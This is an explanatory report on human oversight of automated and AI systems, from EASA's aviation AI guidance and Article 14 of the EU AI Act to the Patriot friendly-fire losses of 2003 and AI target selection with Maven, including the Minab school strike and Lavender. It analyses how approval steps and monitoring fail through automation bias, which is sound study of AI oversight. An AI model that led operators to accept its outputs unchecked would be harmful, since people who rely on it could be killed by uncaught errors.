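- During an action, the software should explain decisions with long-term effects.
- In an emergency, the explanation can wait until afterwards, when somebody has time to take it in.

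Users should also be able to request more detail, and training should teach them enough about the system to work out the reasons for many of its outputs themselves. Step-by-step explanations like those that helped radiologists would be far too long for a pilot who has seconds to act.

The software should also be able to negotiate. If it finds a better plan than the pilot's, it should propose the plan with its reasons and accept a refusal. When equipment fails, it should identify the root cause, recommend a response and describe the consequences. The crew of Air France 447 never received a diagnosis of the root cause. Pilots should also be able to hand over tasks to the software, for example by asking it to handle the radio for the rest of the flight or run one check.

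If the software uses natural speech, it should detect misunderstandings, stay quiet while others are talking and tell users its limits. EASA warns that human-like conversation can make people expect too much of a system.

EASA concedes that current technology may not be able to meet some of these objectives, so it restricts what designers may use machine learning for. At first, it will not accept machine learning in software that needs either of the two highest assurance levels, which in aircraft correspond to failures with catastrophic or hazardous effects. The model also has to stay frozen after approval, so it can't keep learning in service.

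The restriction protects passengers only if the manufacturer rates the hazard correctly. Boeing mistakenly rated a false activation of MCAS as "major", one step below "hazardous". The restriction could allow a learning system with the same mistaken rating.

### Trials with pilots

EASA wants designers to involve user representatives from planning to certification, and to document how they did so. In the EU research project HAIKU, for example, researchers tested prototypes in simulators with licensed pilots and controllers, according to the EUROCONTROL paper.

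One prototype, FOCUS, helps a lone pilot who has been startled, for example by a lightning strike. Startle can disrupt a person's thinking for about 20 seconds. FOCUS works in four steps:

1. Sensors measure the pilot's breathing, heart rate and skin conductance, and a trained model detects startle.
2. An eye tracker records where the pilot is looking.
3. The software compares this with where the pilot should be looking, according to the emergency procedure and the aircraft's state.
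4. If the two differ, it highlights the right instrument, then moves on to the next one.

In two rounds of simulation, FOCUS helped startled airline pilots quickly regain situation awareness and control, but the scenario was a lightning strike, for which a procedure exists. If its sensors were wrong or the emergency did not match any procedure, FOCUS would be less useful and could direct the pilot to the wrong instrument.

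A second prototype, COMBI, helps two pilots choose a new destination when storms close both the planned airport and the alternate. Crews usually need 12 to 15 minutes to weigh fuel, runway length, maintenance and passengers' connections. COMBI suggests up to three airports in less than a minute, and the pilots can question its choices. The paper classes it as "2A/2B", which suggests that even specialists find the boundary between cooperation (2A) and collaboration (2B) hard to apply. EASA tells designers to assume the higher level when in doubt.

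The time saved is useful only if pilots still check the suggestions. Radiologists who received a list of five diagnoses often adopted the first one even when it was wrong, and a list of airports could have a similar effect. A good trial would therefore include some bad suggestions. The EUROCONTROL paper also recommends that crews practise with the AI failing or unavailable, so they learn to recover.

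### One pilot at the controls

Manufacturers have proposed letting a single pilot fly an airliner during cruise, an arrangement called extended minimum-crew operations. Two pilots would take off and land together, but during cruise one would rest while the other flew. Long-haul flights now carry three or four pilots so that two can always be at the controls. Airlines would save money and need fewer pilots. Supporters argue that cruise is the quietest part of the flight and that the autopilot does most of the flying.

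EASA commissioned a study of the idea and published the results in 2025. The researchers found too little evidence that, with today's cockpits, these flights would be as safe as flights with two pilots at the controls. A lone pilot might fall asleep or become incapacitated without anyone noticing, and would have nobody to cross-check decisions. A colleague woken in an emergency would need time to become fully alert. Toilet breaks would also be a problem. The researchers left open whether a better cockpit could solve these problems.

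Pilots' unions, including ECA, oppose the idea altogether. They regard the second pilot as a safety system that no current technology can replace and suspect that the main motive is to cut costs. Airbus, which has worked on single-pilot cruise for its A350, replied in 2021 that it had decades of experience using new technology to make aircraft safer.

That record is real, but most of it comes from technology that supported two pilots, so it is weak evidence about using technology in place of one of them. The unions' concern about sudden failures is also well founded. On Air France 447, the resting captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, and by then the aircraft had stalled. A pilot on a break can help with a problem that develops slowly, such as a change of destination, but may arrive too late to help with a sudden failure.

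AI does not yet offer a way around this. EASA's example of Level 2B is a virtual co-pilot in an aircraft with a reduced crew. But if flight safety depended on that software as it now depends on a second pilot, its failure would probably count as hazardous or catastrophic, and EASA's initial limits would exclude the software.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has its own requirement for human oversight. Article 14 says that providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge must be able to:

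- understand what the system can and can't do, and spot malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

Few laws mention automation bias by name, but the Pakistani trial of physicians trained to use AI suggests that knowing about the problem offers little protection against it. Being able to override a system helps only if the person notices the error in time.

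Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to aircraft indirectly. The Act leaves aircraft to aviation law, but its Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that future aviation rules on AI must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14. EASA has drafted specifications in response.

The Act's duties for high-risk AI were due to start in August 2026 or August 2027, according to the European Commission's proposal for an amendment, published on IPEX. The final amendment, in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported that month. The later date is for AI in regulated products. Aircraft makers will also have to wait for the aviation rules, which will determine what they have to do.

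Level 3 will be the hardest to fit with Article 14, which requires human oversight. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about EASA's latest draft guidance, describes two forms of oversight for this level: "remote", in which a person steps in after an alert, and "delegated", in which a separate system replaces the human supervisor. Delegated oversight is difficult to reconcile with Article 14 unless a person can still intervene in some way.

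### Where the rulemaking stands

EASA published its first formal proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It contains draft specifications for trustworthy AI and guidance on how to meet them. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) describes it as the first of two stages. EASA's consultation list shows that the consultation stayed open for four months, until 10 March 2026, rather than the three months AIN reported.

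In September 2026, EASA still described the specifications as a proposal and did not list a second proposal among its recent work. EASA's terms of reference for the full task cover rules on aircrew, controllers' licences, air traffic services and airports, among others.

In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of the concept paper, open for comment until 12 August. The draft adds Level 3 and more techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. According to mefby, it also covers large language models, under strict limits. The EUROCONTROL paper said that the AI Act bans these models from safety-critical systems, but the Act contains no such general ban.

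### What practitioners find hard to apply

*Human-AI Teaming – Challenges from a Practitioner's Perspective* (Van Droogenbroeck, Rankova and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop with 20 people working on AI assistants for cockpits, air traffic control and airports. The participants asked whether their systems needed teaming or would work better as tools, and how to create trust and make the interaction smooth. The researchers concluded that current levels of automation are not sufficient for effective teaming.

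The workshop lasted 25 minutes, and the group that listed the most challenges won a badge. This format is good for collecting problems but poor for identifying the most serious ones. Creating trust is the wrong goal if the system doesn't deserve it. Van Droogenbroeck and colleagues cite experiments in which showing users more about a system's reasoning did not necessarily improve results, so designers cannot simply add information until users are satisfied.

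The people who would use these systems also have reservations. In an EASA survey, aviation professionals rated their acceptance of AI at 4.4 out of 7 on average, and about two thirds rejected at least one of eight imagined uses. They were also concerned about deskilling. Systems like FOCUS raise a more personal worry, because pilots need a medical certificate to fly and recordings of their heart rate or startle reactions could count against them. Removing the sensors that make these recordings could make pilots more willing to accept such a system, but it would then be unable to detect startle.

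The amount of detail is another burden. The EUROCONTROL paper turns the general aims into 165 requirements in eight areas, from design to whether the organisation is ready for the system. The project teams that tried them on three research prototypes found the approach acceptable, but they didn't face an airline's deadlines or a certification decision.

Designers also have little experience to learn from. Today's cockpit requirements grew out of decades of incident reports and accidents. According to the paper, the switch to electronic cockpit displays at first brought a series of accidents involving automation. No AI system in civil aviation yet shares tasks with pilots and negotiates with them, so designers have to rely on simulators to find out how such a team fails.

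## Patriot missile crews and the friendly fire of 2003

Armies have used weapons that can fire by themselves for decades. One is the US Army's Patriot air defence system, a supervised weapon that can select a target and launch a missile while its crew only watches. Like the software on the 737 MAX, Patriot's computer followed programmed criteria and did not learn from data. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three people aboard the two aircraft. Such attacks on one's own side are called friendly fire.

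### How Patriot chooses and engages a target

A Patriot battery typically has a radar, a control station and several launchers, according to CSIS's *Patriot*. The Army designed the system to shoot down aircraft, and later versions can also engage ballistic missiles, cruise missiles and some drones.

The radar follows each object in the sky as a track. The computer classifies the track by features such as its flight path and its response to Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), a radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically with a code. In Iraq, coalition aircraft used an unencrypted code called Mode 1 and an encrypted one called Mode 4. A missing answer is weak evidence of an enemy, because a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder doesn't answer either.

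*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two firing modes. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot cannot fire until an operator authorises it, so a human is in the loop. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so the human is on the loop. The operator can still abort a missile in flight.

Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and the system is more likely to misclassify what it detects. The Army therefore told crews at first not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews needed it against Iraqi Scud missiles. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but Hawley recalls that the Army came home with unwarranted trust in automatic mode.

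### The Tornado, 22 March 2003

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, reports that the Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. As it began to descend, its flight path met Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew's screen showed a symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. The battery sent an IFF query and got no answer.

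The crew had about one minute to decide. They fired in self-defence and hit the Tornado at just under 18,000 feet, killing the pilot and navigator instantly. The inquiry judged that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

Several earlier failures had left the crew with little to go on:

- The classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.
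- The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely in its power supply. It had passed a check on the ground, and the cockpit may not have shown the failure. A procedure existed for aircraft without IFF, but the airmen could use it only if they knew theirs had failed.
- Nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into the battery's equipment, so it could query only Mode 4. A Mode 1 answer might have identified the Tornado, although a power failure could have silenced both.
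- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and could not see the wider air picture.

The planners who set the Tornado's return route had not taken the position of the Patriot batteries into account either.

US Central Command, which ran the war, found no negligence. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), its investigators concluded that the crew had followed the rules of engagement. The British inquiry agreed but counted those rules among the causes, because they were not strict enough to protect a friendly aircraft that Patriot had misclassified.

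### The F/A-18, 2 April 2003

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted an additional check before any launch. Patriot units therefore put their launchers on standby, which prevented them from firing, but left the system in automatic mode.

On 2 April, the Patriot system reported a ballistic missile that, in Hawley's account, was a false track caused by electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. The director either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, in which the first available launcher would fire as soon as it was ready. A launcher fired. Instead of a ballistic missile, the Patriot missile's seeker found an F/A-18 returning to an aircraft carrier. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

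Military investigators, however, found that two batteries had mistaken White's aircraft for an Iraqi missile and that soldiers had violated launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. The published summary did not explain either finding, although it took more than 20 months to appear (Ricks, 2004, *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*).

The difference between the accounts affects the remedy, because a reliable IFF answer could have cleared the jet only if the batteries were tracking the jet itself. A false track has no transponder to answer the query. Hawley's version is more detailed and explains how a launch could happen without an order to fire, but his claim that the crew never knew they were shooting at an aircraft is partly inference.

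| | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot's classification | Anti-radiation missile | Ballistic missile |
| Source of the error | Broad criteria and a missing IFF answer | A false radar track, according to Hawley |
| What a person decided | To fire in self-defence | To make the launchers ready |
| What that person did not know | That the target was a friendly aircraft | That ready launchers would fire by themselves |

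### Rare errors among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot's missile defence in Iraq "a substantial success". Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Eight of the interceptions certainly worked and the ninth probably did, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths.

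Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, so Patriot shot down one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 sorties. But US Patriot units fired at only 11 targets in the whole war, and two of them (18%) were friendly aircraft. As with sepsis alerts, the share of false alarms was high because real cases were rare.

The board identified three shortfalls. Mode 4 IFF "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises. Patriot, warships and radar aircraft did not share data the way commanders assumed they did, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. The board recommended giving operators more control.

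### Hawley's explanation

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. In 1992, he wrote a paper warning the Army about relying on Patriot's automatic mode. After the two losses, the general in charge of air defence asked how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

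In *Not by widgets alone* (2011), an Armed Forces Journal article, Hawley reports his team's conclusion that engineers had automated every function they could and left operators to catch the computer's mistakes, an arrangement Bainbridge had criticised in 1983. He attributes the crews' automation bias largely to what the Army had taught them. The British inquiry likewise found that the Army trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised recognising generic threats but not false alarms.

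The training also consisted largely of drills. An Army board criticised it for emphasising rote procedures over critical thinking, and accused Patriot's developers and users of "blind faith in technology". According to Hawley, the Army had reduced the training and experience of its crews after 1991, apparently because it assumed that a more automated system needs less skill.

Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. US policy requires "positive human control" of such weapons, but he says nobody has clearly defined the term and officials may think "a warm body" at the controls is enough. An operator can have full authority to stop a launch but not know enough about the system to recognise when to do so.

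The British inquiry and the Defense Science Board support much of this analysis, but two incidents are too few to show how much difference training would have made. In the Tornado case, even a well-trained crew would have had a faulty classification, no IFF response and one minute to decide.

### Why a human approval step was not enough

The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado describes a crew that chose to launch, although Hawley links both losses to automatic mode. The crew's main evidence was the symbol on the screen and the missing IFF reply. The computer had used the same missing reply to classify the target, so the IFF query added no new information, though it may have looked like a second check.

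An approval step catches such an error only if the person has information the computer lacks, or has time to get it. A working link to headquarters might have provided that information. By the standards of the NATO working group on meaningful control, the crew were free to choose but understood too little of the situation.

Putting the launchers on standby before the F/A-18 was lost was also meant to give people some control over firing. It failed because standby applied to the launchers and not to the decision to fire at a particular target, so the tactical director could release a missile without intending to. This was a form of mode confusion, which may also have contributed to the crash of Air France 447.

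The Army later added a feature called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly before Patriot engages a track. It would have prevented an accidental launch on 2 April, but a director who believed the false track was a real missile might have consented anyway. The feature would not have saved the Tornado, because the crew that shot it down meant to fire.

### The cost of waiting

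Slower approval can also kill people. Hawley accepts that ballistic missiles leave too little time for a person to take part in each step, and that a large salvo could overwhelm operators who insist on it. In those situations, trusting the system too little is as dangerous as trusting it too much. Commanders in Iraq also feared chemical warheads, and a single missed missile carrying one could have killed far more people than the two errors did.

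After the second loss, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the war, since a ballistic missile would often land before permission came. Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot had to stop, so nobody found out what harm the delay would have done.

Many precautions take no time at the moment of firing, so speed and safety conflict less than this suggests. Narrower criteria, loaded IFF codes and return routes that avoid the batteries would all have helped the Tornado. The British commander who reviewed the inquiry also recommended that every aircraft test its IFF with a control authority after take-off and that the cockpit show a warning for every kind of IFF failure.

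How long a crew can wait before firing also depends on the target. The Patriot crew would probably not have shot down the Tornado if they had waited, but they could have been killed if the target had really been an anti-radiation missile.

### What the US Army changed

Besides adding Weapon Safe, the Army increased oversight of decisions to fire and accepted that Patriot is sometimes wrong. Trainees now practise situations like those of 2003 and learn to query the system to test its classifications.

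By 2017, however, training was still not much longer, and Hawley reported that soldiers moved to other jobs before they became proficient. Similar mistakes still occurred in tests of new software, particularly when events did not follow the script. Hawley's team had shown Patriot crews a form of training based on deliberate practice with expert instructors, with good results. Units could then obtain the extra training equipment, but according to Armed Forces Journal, little was done to restructure the training itself.

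Hawley also blames the way the Pentagon buys weapons. The Pentagon sets detailed requirements at the start and leaves most of the realistic testing until the design is nearly complete, when changes are difficult. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the 2003 losses as one of four cases to support a similar theory, that flaws in acquisition and software development contribute to military accidents.

### Friendly fire from 2024 to 2026

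Many of the same causes recurred on 22 December 2024, when the US cruiser Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 in the Red Sea during an attack by Houthi forces from Yemen. Both crew members ejected and survived. A second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind another F/A-18. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* gives details from the Navy's investigation:

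- **Classification:** the ship's crew identified the first jet as an anti-ship cruise missile.
- **IFF:** the ship's system was not working properly, and the sailors on watch didn't know.
- **Isolation:** the data link with other ships and aircraft had been failing, and a radar aircraft overhead also had radar problems. The cruiser had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with its carrier group.
- **Human approval:** the captain decided to fire but had "low situational awareness", and the crew could not help him regain it. They ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

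U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) cites insufficient joint training, poor cohesion and a "lack of forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning sailors did not challenge the error strongly enough. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) also points to rushed training and failed equipment. Neither account blames excessive trust in automation, so they support Hawley on training and awareness more than on automation bias.

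The IFF problem affected other ships too. By December 2025, the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in the ships' combat system and had started 15 training initiatives.

It is too early to say whether the same causes contributed to the loss of three US F-15Es over Kuwait in March 2026. U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributes the loss to Kuwaiti air defences and says the cause is under investigation. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that a Kuwaiti fighter, not a ground battery, may have fired. Kuwaiti forces were on edge because an Iranian drone had killed six US soldiers in the country a day earlier.

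On 4 December 2026, an American aircraft caused the loss of a US F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz, and the pilot ejected safely. According to the military's preliminary assessment, no air defence crew was involved. Toropin (2026) reports in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* that the Pentagon has since replaced the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting".

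## AI that helps military staff choose targets

Staff who plan strikes have to search for targets, often across a whole country, whereas Patriot crews respond to whatever flies towards them, sometimes with a minute to decide. In the US military, AI now does much of the searching and sorting for these staff. The AI is decision support, because people still choose the targets and order the strikes, but it can propose targets faster than people can check them.

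### From sensor data to a strike

The main US example is the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, connected the system to 179 data sources in 2024. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes the steps that soldiers practise with the system. The table combines the two accounts.

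| Step | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Draws a yellow box around possible targets in satellite images or drone video | Confirm or reject the label |
| Identify and locate | Shows data from many sensors on one map | Decide what the object is and whether they may lawfully attack it |
| Prioritise | Looks for patterns across thousands of detections and helps rank targets | Choose which targets to strike |
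| Assign a weapon | Ranks available aircraft or launchers by time to strike, distance and fuel | Select one and request approval |
| Strike | Passes the request up the chain of command | Approve it and give the order |
| Assess | Shows the site afterwards and stores the damage assessment | Judge whether the strike worked |

Computer vision finds objects in images, and large language models answer staff's questions in ordinary language and suggest courses of action. In early 2026, Maven's language model was Anthropic's Claude. Air Force Times reports that Claude ranked targets by importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes. As Defense One (2026) points out, Claude was only one component of Maven. It did not detect objects in images.

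A correct detection can still lead to a wrong strike, because detecting a vehicle does not identify the people inside. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a case from the 2019 US raid on the leader of Islamic State in Barisha, Syria. Maven's computer vision detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, who said they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim.

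### What Maven has done for staffing and speed

The best-known figure comes from exercises that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used to develop Maven. Probasco reports that about 20 people using the system matched the performance of a targeting team of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Many people regard the Iraq team as the most efficient in US military history.

The comparison is impressive but loose. One team was in an exercise and the other was in a war, and computers and communications had improved for twenty years in between. Probasco studied how the Army developed Maven through interviews and a visit to one exercise, and gives no error rates for either team. The study supports the claim that far fewer people can now process the same number of targets, but not that they choose targets equally well.

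Army leaders hoped to go much further and make 1,000 good decisions an hour about whether to strike or dismiss a target. That is one decision every 3.6 seconds. If 20 people split the targets equally and worked alone, each would have 72 seconds per target.

The United States used Maven on a large scale in the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. It hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Harper (2026) reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, put the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days. The first day's rate works out at one target every 86 seconds, but staff may have had longer to review each one, because many people work at once and can prepare targets long before a war.

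Maven grew from about 50,000 users in January to more than 100,000 in September. Every US regional command has the system, and commanders who used to wait hours for new satellite images now get them in minutes with possible targets already marked, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026). Training has had to catch up, and instructors in the U.S. Army's *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training* describe plans for a standard eight-hour, hands-on course for operators. By comparison, the Pakistani physicians who still followed the errors planted in ChatGPT's answers had taken a 20-hour course.

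Experienced users can catch some faults. Soldiers in the 18th Airborne noticed that the detection software was getting worse as the weather changed, and its developers improved it. The developers were working alongside the soldiers in 90-day cycles, which is harder to arrange for 100,000 users.

### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force has run a series of experiments in Las Vegas, called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), to measure what AI adds. The participants were battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. Each experiment tested software for a different part of their job.

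| | First DASH | DASH 2 | DASH 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Decide which actions against a threat are possible, permissible and desirable | Match weapons to targets | Propose courses of action |
| Speed with AI | Average decision time fell to a seventh | Recommendations in under 10 seconds | Up to 90% faster than people, who took about 19 minutes |
| Number of options | More problems handled, no figure given | 30 times as many as people alone | Not given |
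| Quality | "Improved", no figure given | About the same as people | 97% workable from the best software, 48% from people |

Aerospace America reports the results of the first experiment and dates it to June 2025, but TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* includes an Air Force photo of the event from April. MeriTalk reports that seven teams developed software for DASH 2, and the U.S. Department of War gives the results. The DASH 3 results come from an Air Force article quoted by Breaking Defense (2026).

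The Air Force ran the experiments and announced the results itself. According to *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed, accuracy* (Henley, 2025), the team developing the Air Force's new battle management system led DASH 2 and worked with the service's human performance researchers. The researchers' involvement is reassuring, but the Air Force published its figures without the number of participants, the scoring rules or any margin of error.

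The comparison of 97% with 48% is the most striking result but also the least fair. The 97% is for the best software, while the 48% appears to cover all the human plans, so the best human team may have done much better. It is also surprising that trained professionals would produce unworkable plans more than half the time, so the problems may have been unfamiliar or the scoring strict. Finally, the 97% measures the software's recommendations, not the decisions of people using it, and the experiments with doctors showed that a team can do much worse than its software.

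More options are not always useful. In DASH 2, two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. A commander who spent ten seconds on each solution would need 50 minutes to read those for one problem. A person or program has to discard most of them first, and that choice may matter more than the commander's. In one case, only 70% of a program's recommendations were valid, though the Air Force said a single adjustment would have raised this above 90%.

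A fair test would give the same new problems to randomly assigned teams with and without the software, and to the software alone. Experts would score the plans without knowing who or what had made them. The time recorded for each plan would include the time a person took to check and approve it. The test would also need to include some serious mistakes by the software, to measure how often people catch them. This would be realistic, because Breaking Defense reports that planning software made subtle errors in other Air Force tests, although the colonel in charge said his team saw no invented information in DASH 3.

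### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports that more than 150 people were killed, at least 123 of them children. Other counts go up to 175. The United States has not officially acknowledged responsibility.

The building that the US struck in Minab, Iran, had once been part of a military base. By 2016, it had been walled off and turned into a school, according to the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran*. Satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. A US analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main target database, as The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands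 of targets* also reports. Staff at Central Command then prepared the strike using the old information.

Accounts of the AI's role differ. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported that people were at fault. In September, Bloomberg reported that officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review listed over-reliance on AI, outdated intelligence and staff cuts among the causes. *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), relays US press reports that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information about possible targets. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in intelligence.

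These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. The error was already in the database, and no report describes an AI system mistaking the school for a base from imagery. If the officials are right, the staff mistakenly took the absence of a warning as a sign that someone or something had checked the data. NHS readers seem to have made a similar mistake in searching mammograms less carefully when they saw no AI mark.

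A third account is more damaging to the commanders. Sources told CNN that the software used to develop targets contained warnings to recheck old intelligence, but officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If so, better warnings would not have been enough. Until the Pentagon publishes its review, outsiders can't tell how much each failure contributed.

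Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. This could prevent a similar error, because comparing thousands of old and new satellite images is tedious for people and well suited to software. However, the software would need current images and access to notes like the one from 2019.

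### Civilian deaths in Somalia

Supporters of military AI argue that it can make strikes more accurate. Somalia offers a rare before-and-after comparison, because Maven's computer vision arrived there in December 2017 and the monitoring group Airwars had been counting strikes for a decade. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures:

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
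|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in deaths reflects the larger number of strikes, but deaths per strike also rose by about a third. This does not show that Maven caused the increase, because shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened the rules for strikes there. The Pentagon also rarely discloses which strikes used AI. But the figures weaken any claim that Maven made strikes in Somalia visibly safer for civilians.

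Poor records of when AI was used make it hard even for the military to compare the error rates of strikes with and without it. In February 2024, the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Airwars reports that Central Command's chief technology officer credited computer vision with helping to find them. Central Command later said it "did not know" whether AI had been involved, according to Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’*.

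### The dispute over Lavender

The most specific allegations about hurried approval concern Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation called *Lavender* in +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They described an AI system, also called Lavender, that scored Gaza's residents on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and that at one point had marked as many as 37,000 people.

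According to the officers, staff checked a sample of several hundred names early in the war and found that about 90% belonged to these groups. Commanders then approved the list for general use. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man, and called himself a "stamp of approval". Those wrongly marked included police officers, relatives of militants and people who shared a militant's name.

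If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it would have been marked wrongly. This is not an estimate of deaths, because the military did not attack everyone on the list. The true error rate could be higher or lower, since staff could only check the names against other intelligence, which may have been wrong too.

The Israeli military rejected this account. It said that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. The military's rules require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that an attack would be lawful.

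Part of the disagreement is about what the software does. The Guardian reported in 2024 that an Israeli intelligence officer had told a conference the year before that his unit used machine learning to find unknown militants by their similarity to known ones. His account makes the military's broad denial harder to accept, although he also stressed that people made the decisions. The rest of the disagreement is about practice, and there both sides could be accurate, because the military described what its rules require and the officers described what they did under pressure. Six anonymous sources cannot establish how common 20-second reviews were. Records of how long analysts spent on each name and how many names they rejected could show this, but the military has not released any.

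### An experiment with 9,000 people

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested automation bias in a military task with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile. They then received advice from what they believed was either a human analyst or an AI system, and could change their answers. The researchers also varied whether they described the adviser as highly competent or less so.

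People who knew the least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and this bias levelled off among people who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with limited knowledge overestimate their competence. Responses also depended on how difficult the task was and how competent the adviser was supposed to be.

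If soldiers follow the same pattern, a short introduction to AI could make them trust it more than they would with no training. This would be a concern for an eight-hour course, particularly if it mainly teaches which buttons to press. However, the experiment compared people who already differed in their knowledge and did not train anyone.

Trained officers may also behave differently from the public. They know the aircraft or terrain, have practised procedures and can face punishment for a mistake, while survey participants lose nothing if they misidentify a picture. But officers also work under time pressure and within a hierarchy that may reward speed. Patriot crews were professionals whose training had taught them to trust the system. The experiment therefore provides better evidence that knowledge affects trust than of how often officers would follow wrong advice.

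### What the rules require of human judgement

Defense Department Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, is the main US policy on autonomy in weapons. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation, and the directive does not require a person to approve every attack. Weapons that select and attack targets without further human action generally need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. Exceptions include automated air defence under human supervision.

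Maven is not an autonomous weapon under the directive, because people select the targets. The strictest review therefore applies to weapons that act alone, even though software that helps people choose 1,000 targets a day may have more influence on who dies. The directive also sets no minimum for how long people must consider a target.

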